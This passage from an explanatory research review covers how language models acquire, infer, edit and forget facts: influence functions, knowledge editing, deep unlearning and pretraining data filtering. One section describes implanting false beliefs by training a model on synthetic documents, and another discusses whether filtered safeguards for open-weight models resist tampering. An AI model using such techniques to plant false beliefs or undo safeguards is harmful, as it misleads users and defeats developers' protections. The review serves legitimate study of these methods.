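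Later studies searched more text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ranked all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion weights. For 52% of facts, their influence method put a passage stating the fact in its top ten. An ordinary keyword search managed this for 85%. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a top-ranked passage, the passages chosen by influence raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much. (This comparison favours influence functions, which estimate the effect of just such a small adjustment.)

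Some of the influential passages supplied only a premise. When the model had to give the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other passages suggest that the model took a shortcut. It correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but it may have guessed the city from his name, since the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu.

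Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematics that the models solved in writing. They ranked 5 million documents for two models and looked for the answers in the top 500:

| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
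| Mathematics questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematics questions, the researchers counted an answer as found even if its steps were spread over several documents. Many of the steps did appear elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but the influential documents tended to show a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's 100 most influential documents always included code or formulas for calculating slopes. The models therefore seem to have learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. But the researchers searched only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents that mattered more.

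Retraining a model without a document is a better check of whether the document mattered than a high influence ranking. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this check on 15 grammatical patterns. For example, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 sentences that influence functions ranked highest among those not containing it, about 2.5% of the training text. Accuracy fell more than when they removed similar sentences at random, for every pattern in all five models, and the median difference was about 12 percentage points. Influence functions can evidently find useful indirect evidence, at least for grammar in small models.

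The evidence for facts is weaker. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences supporting particular facts, then examined the facts a model learned only with those sentences. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both items in the fact, while 66% mentioned only one. A sentence that mentions only Paris might supply a premise, or it might make "Paris" a more likely answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't always produce a matching change in its behaviour.

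Fully retraining a large model takes too much compute, so *Rewriting History* (2025) repeats only a short stretch of pretraining. It takes the batch of text that OLMo 2 models processed just before they learned a fact, replaces documents that mention the fact's two items together, and tests whether the models still learn the fact.

### Changing a fact and its consequences

Suppose researchers edit a model to output Stevie Wonder as the performer of "Imagine". If the edit works properly, the model should also output Lula as the mother of the song's performer.

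*MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers to multi-hop questions that depend on that fact. In one experiment, researchers updated GPT-J with facts that had changed in the real world. Every editing method except fine-tuning made the model state the new facts almost perfectly, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions dropped well below what it had been before editing. Accuracy improved substantially when the model wrote out its steps, but fell when the researchers made hundreds or thousands of edits at once.

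*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) also reports that leading editing methods often failed to carry a change through to related facts. They failed even though its benchmark, RippleEdits, covers only single edits and consequences at most two hops away.

A model may keep an old conclusion after an edit to a fact behind it because the model stores that fact in more than one place. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo used one copy of a new fact for the first step of a two-step question and another copy, in later layers, for the second step. An edit to one copy could leave the other unchanged. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests edited facts separately in each step and tries repeating an edit in several layers. The old conclusion may also survive if the model stored the conclusion itself separately,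 as Yang and colleagues warned.

Another approach is to train the model on many documents that treat the new fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with direct editing and with prompts that asserted the fact. They used 24 false facts, including that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each, they trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

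To measure how far the belief spread, the researchers gave the models tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on the documents usually acted on the false fact, but directly edited models mostly didn't. They then told the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles. The prompted models often gave up the belief, while those trained on documents mostly kept it.

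Some of the implanted beliefs were less firm. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it. In a smaller model, a linear probe could also distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones.

These results are more encouraging than those for editing, but they don't clearly show that the model inferred the consequences. The researchers wrote the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true. That description included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have read some of the consequences it later gave. The researchers also found that varied documents spread a belief better than paraphrases of the description. This may mean that anyone correcting a fact should state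 many of its consequences too.

Writing out reasoning steps can spread an implanted error as well as a correction. In *MQuAKE*, it helps a model use the new fact. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, it might have exposed a falsehood by bringing up contradictions, but it rarely did. When they gave the reasoning model Qwen3 up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about six implanted falsehoods, the extra reasoning made almost no difference. Once the model had settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it seldom changed that answer.

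### Deleting enough facts

Unlearning methods try to remove a fact from a trained model without retraining it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that deleting a fact achieves little if the remaining facts imply it. In their example, unlearning removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but leaves the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father.

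They define deep unlearning as removing enough facts that nobody could deduce the target from what remains. Let K be the facts the model knows, U the facts removed from it, and R the rules of deduction. If Ω stands for everything that follows from a set of facts under the rules, the method has deeply unlearned the target k when

k ∉ Ω(K without U, R)

To find the smallest sufficient set for the Ross family, suppose that the model knows each relationship in both directions and that nobody has remarried:

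| Link | Known facts |
|---|---|
| Camila and Wyatt | Camila's child is Wyatt; Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| Camila and Xavier | Camila's husband is Xavier; Xavier's wife is Camila |
| Xavier and Wyatt | Xavier's child is Wyatt; Wyatt's father is Xavier |

Both facts in the first row must be deleted, because each implies the other. They could still be inferred through Xavier unless both facts in either the second or the third row are deleted too. Deleting only one fact from that row would not be enough, since "Xavier's wife is Camila" still implies that Camila's husband is Xavier. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains four of the six facts.

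If we add Wyatt's sister, Nora, there are six pairs of relatives and twelve facts, and any unbroken path of links from Camila to Wyatt reveals the target. The smallest deletion that breaks every path cuts all three links to Camila or all three to Wyatt, which removes six facts, so forgetting one relationship means losing every family fact about one of the two people.

Wu and colleagues built a larger version with 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on the facts and tried four unlearning methods on 55 targets, one at a time. Some targets required removing more than ten facts. The researchers measured recall, the share of a sufficient set that a method removed, and accuracy, the share of other facts that the model kept. (They used minimal sets, meaning that every fact in the set is needed. A target can have several.)

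No method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. Among results with at least 80% recall, the highest accuracy was 77%, so the model lost nearly a quarter of its other facts when one was removed. This result came from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the target less probable. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage. The lost facts were mainly other family relationships, while biographical facts survived better.

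Even with 80% recall, it can still be possible to deduce the target fact. In the three-person example, a method that removed three of the four facts would score 75%, but anyone could still deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes a method that searches for the paths by which a model could recover the target, then cuts them at the lowest total cost. The method gives more weight to facts the model has more confidence in, and it tests each model on the facts that model retains. Testing on retained facts matters because, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out, a model may never have learned a fact well, which makes unlearning look more successful than it was. The 2025 paper uses a strong language model to try to reconstruct the fact.

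Deep unlearning requires more than a model failing to answer. A model that can't answer immediately might still know both premises and combine them when it writes out its steps, and a person could always ask for the premises and draw the conclusion. The definition is incomplete because it covers only deduction by known rules. For example, Wyatt's surname and birth year would still suggest who his parents are.

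### Filtering the training text

Removing documents before training avoids the need to unlearn their contents, but a model may still deduce those contents from the documents that remain. Treutlein and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that a model could infer the removed information from scattered hints. If a model can identify a city from distances alone, it might reconstruct a dangerous procedure from harmless papers that each mention one detail.

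There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen reliably. GPT-3.5 often failed to name the right city despite plentiful, consistent evidence, and hints in ordinary text would be fewer and less regular. But current models are much stronger, and one that reasons in writing can reach the conclusion after training if it recalls the right premises and combines them.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Anyone can download and retrain these models, and retraining may undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

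Sindlinger and colleagues retrained a model after removing every Wikipedia sentence they could find that mentioned both items in a fact. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the items, if that item was not very common. Of the 3,221 facts tested, the original model answered about 660 correctly. The filtered model got 261 of those (40%) wrong, but it correctly answered about 160 that the original had got wrong, so overall accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The researchers think the gains came partly from filtering out tempting wrong answers. With Warsaw removed, for example, a model choosing the Czech capital is more likely to pick Prague.

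The filtered model still answered the other 60% correctly, but inference probably explains only some of these answers. For a rare name, the filter removed nearly every mention, so the model had few premises left to combine. It may have picked a birthplace based on the sound of a name, and the filter may have missed nicknames or unusual spellings. The test was also multiple-choice, with about 32 options on average, although a model had to choose correctly across three different wordings.

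Dai and colleagues' results are better evidence that narrow filters can miss important data. For the five grammatical patterns where they could make the comparison, removing 60,000 influential sentences without the pattern did more harm than removing 60,000 sentences that contained it. A filter that removed only direct examples would have left the more useful evidence in place. The same may not be true of a specialized procedure, since few documents may bear on it, while many ordinary sentences support a rule of grammar.

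None of these results directly shows whether a large model can reconstruct a removed body of knowledge from the hints left in a real corpus. The retraining experiments used small models and removed separate facts or grammatical evidence, and the work on tamper resistance concerns attempts to restore knowledge through further training. A direct test would compare a model trained without the documents that state the conclusions with one trained without those documents or the supporting premises. It would also need a control for the amount of text removed. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), which studies whether facts deleted from Persian text can reach a model through English, includes such a control by removing random sentences that don't mention the relevant people or things. If only the model that kept the premises could answer, even with written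 steps, it would probably have reconstructed the missing knowledge.
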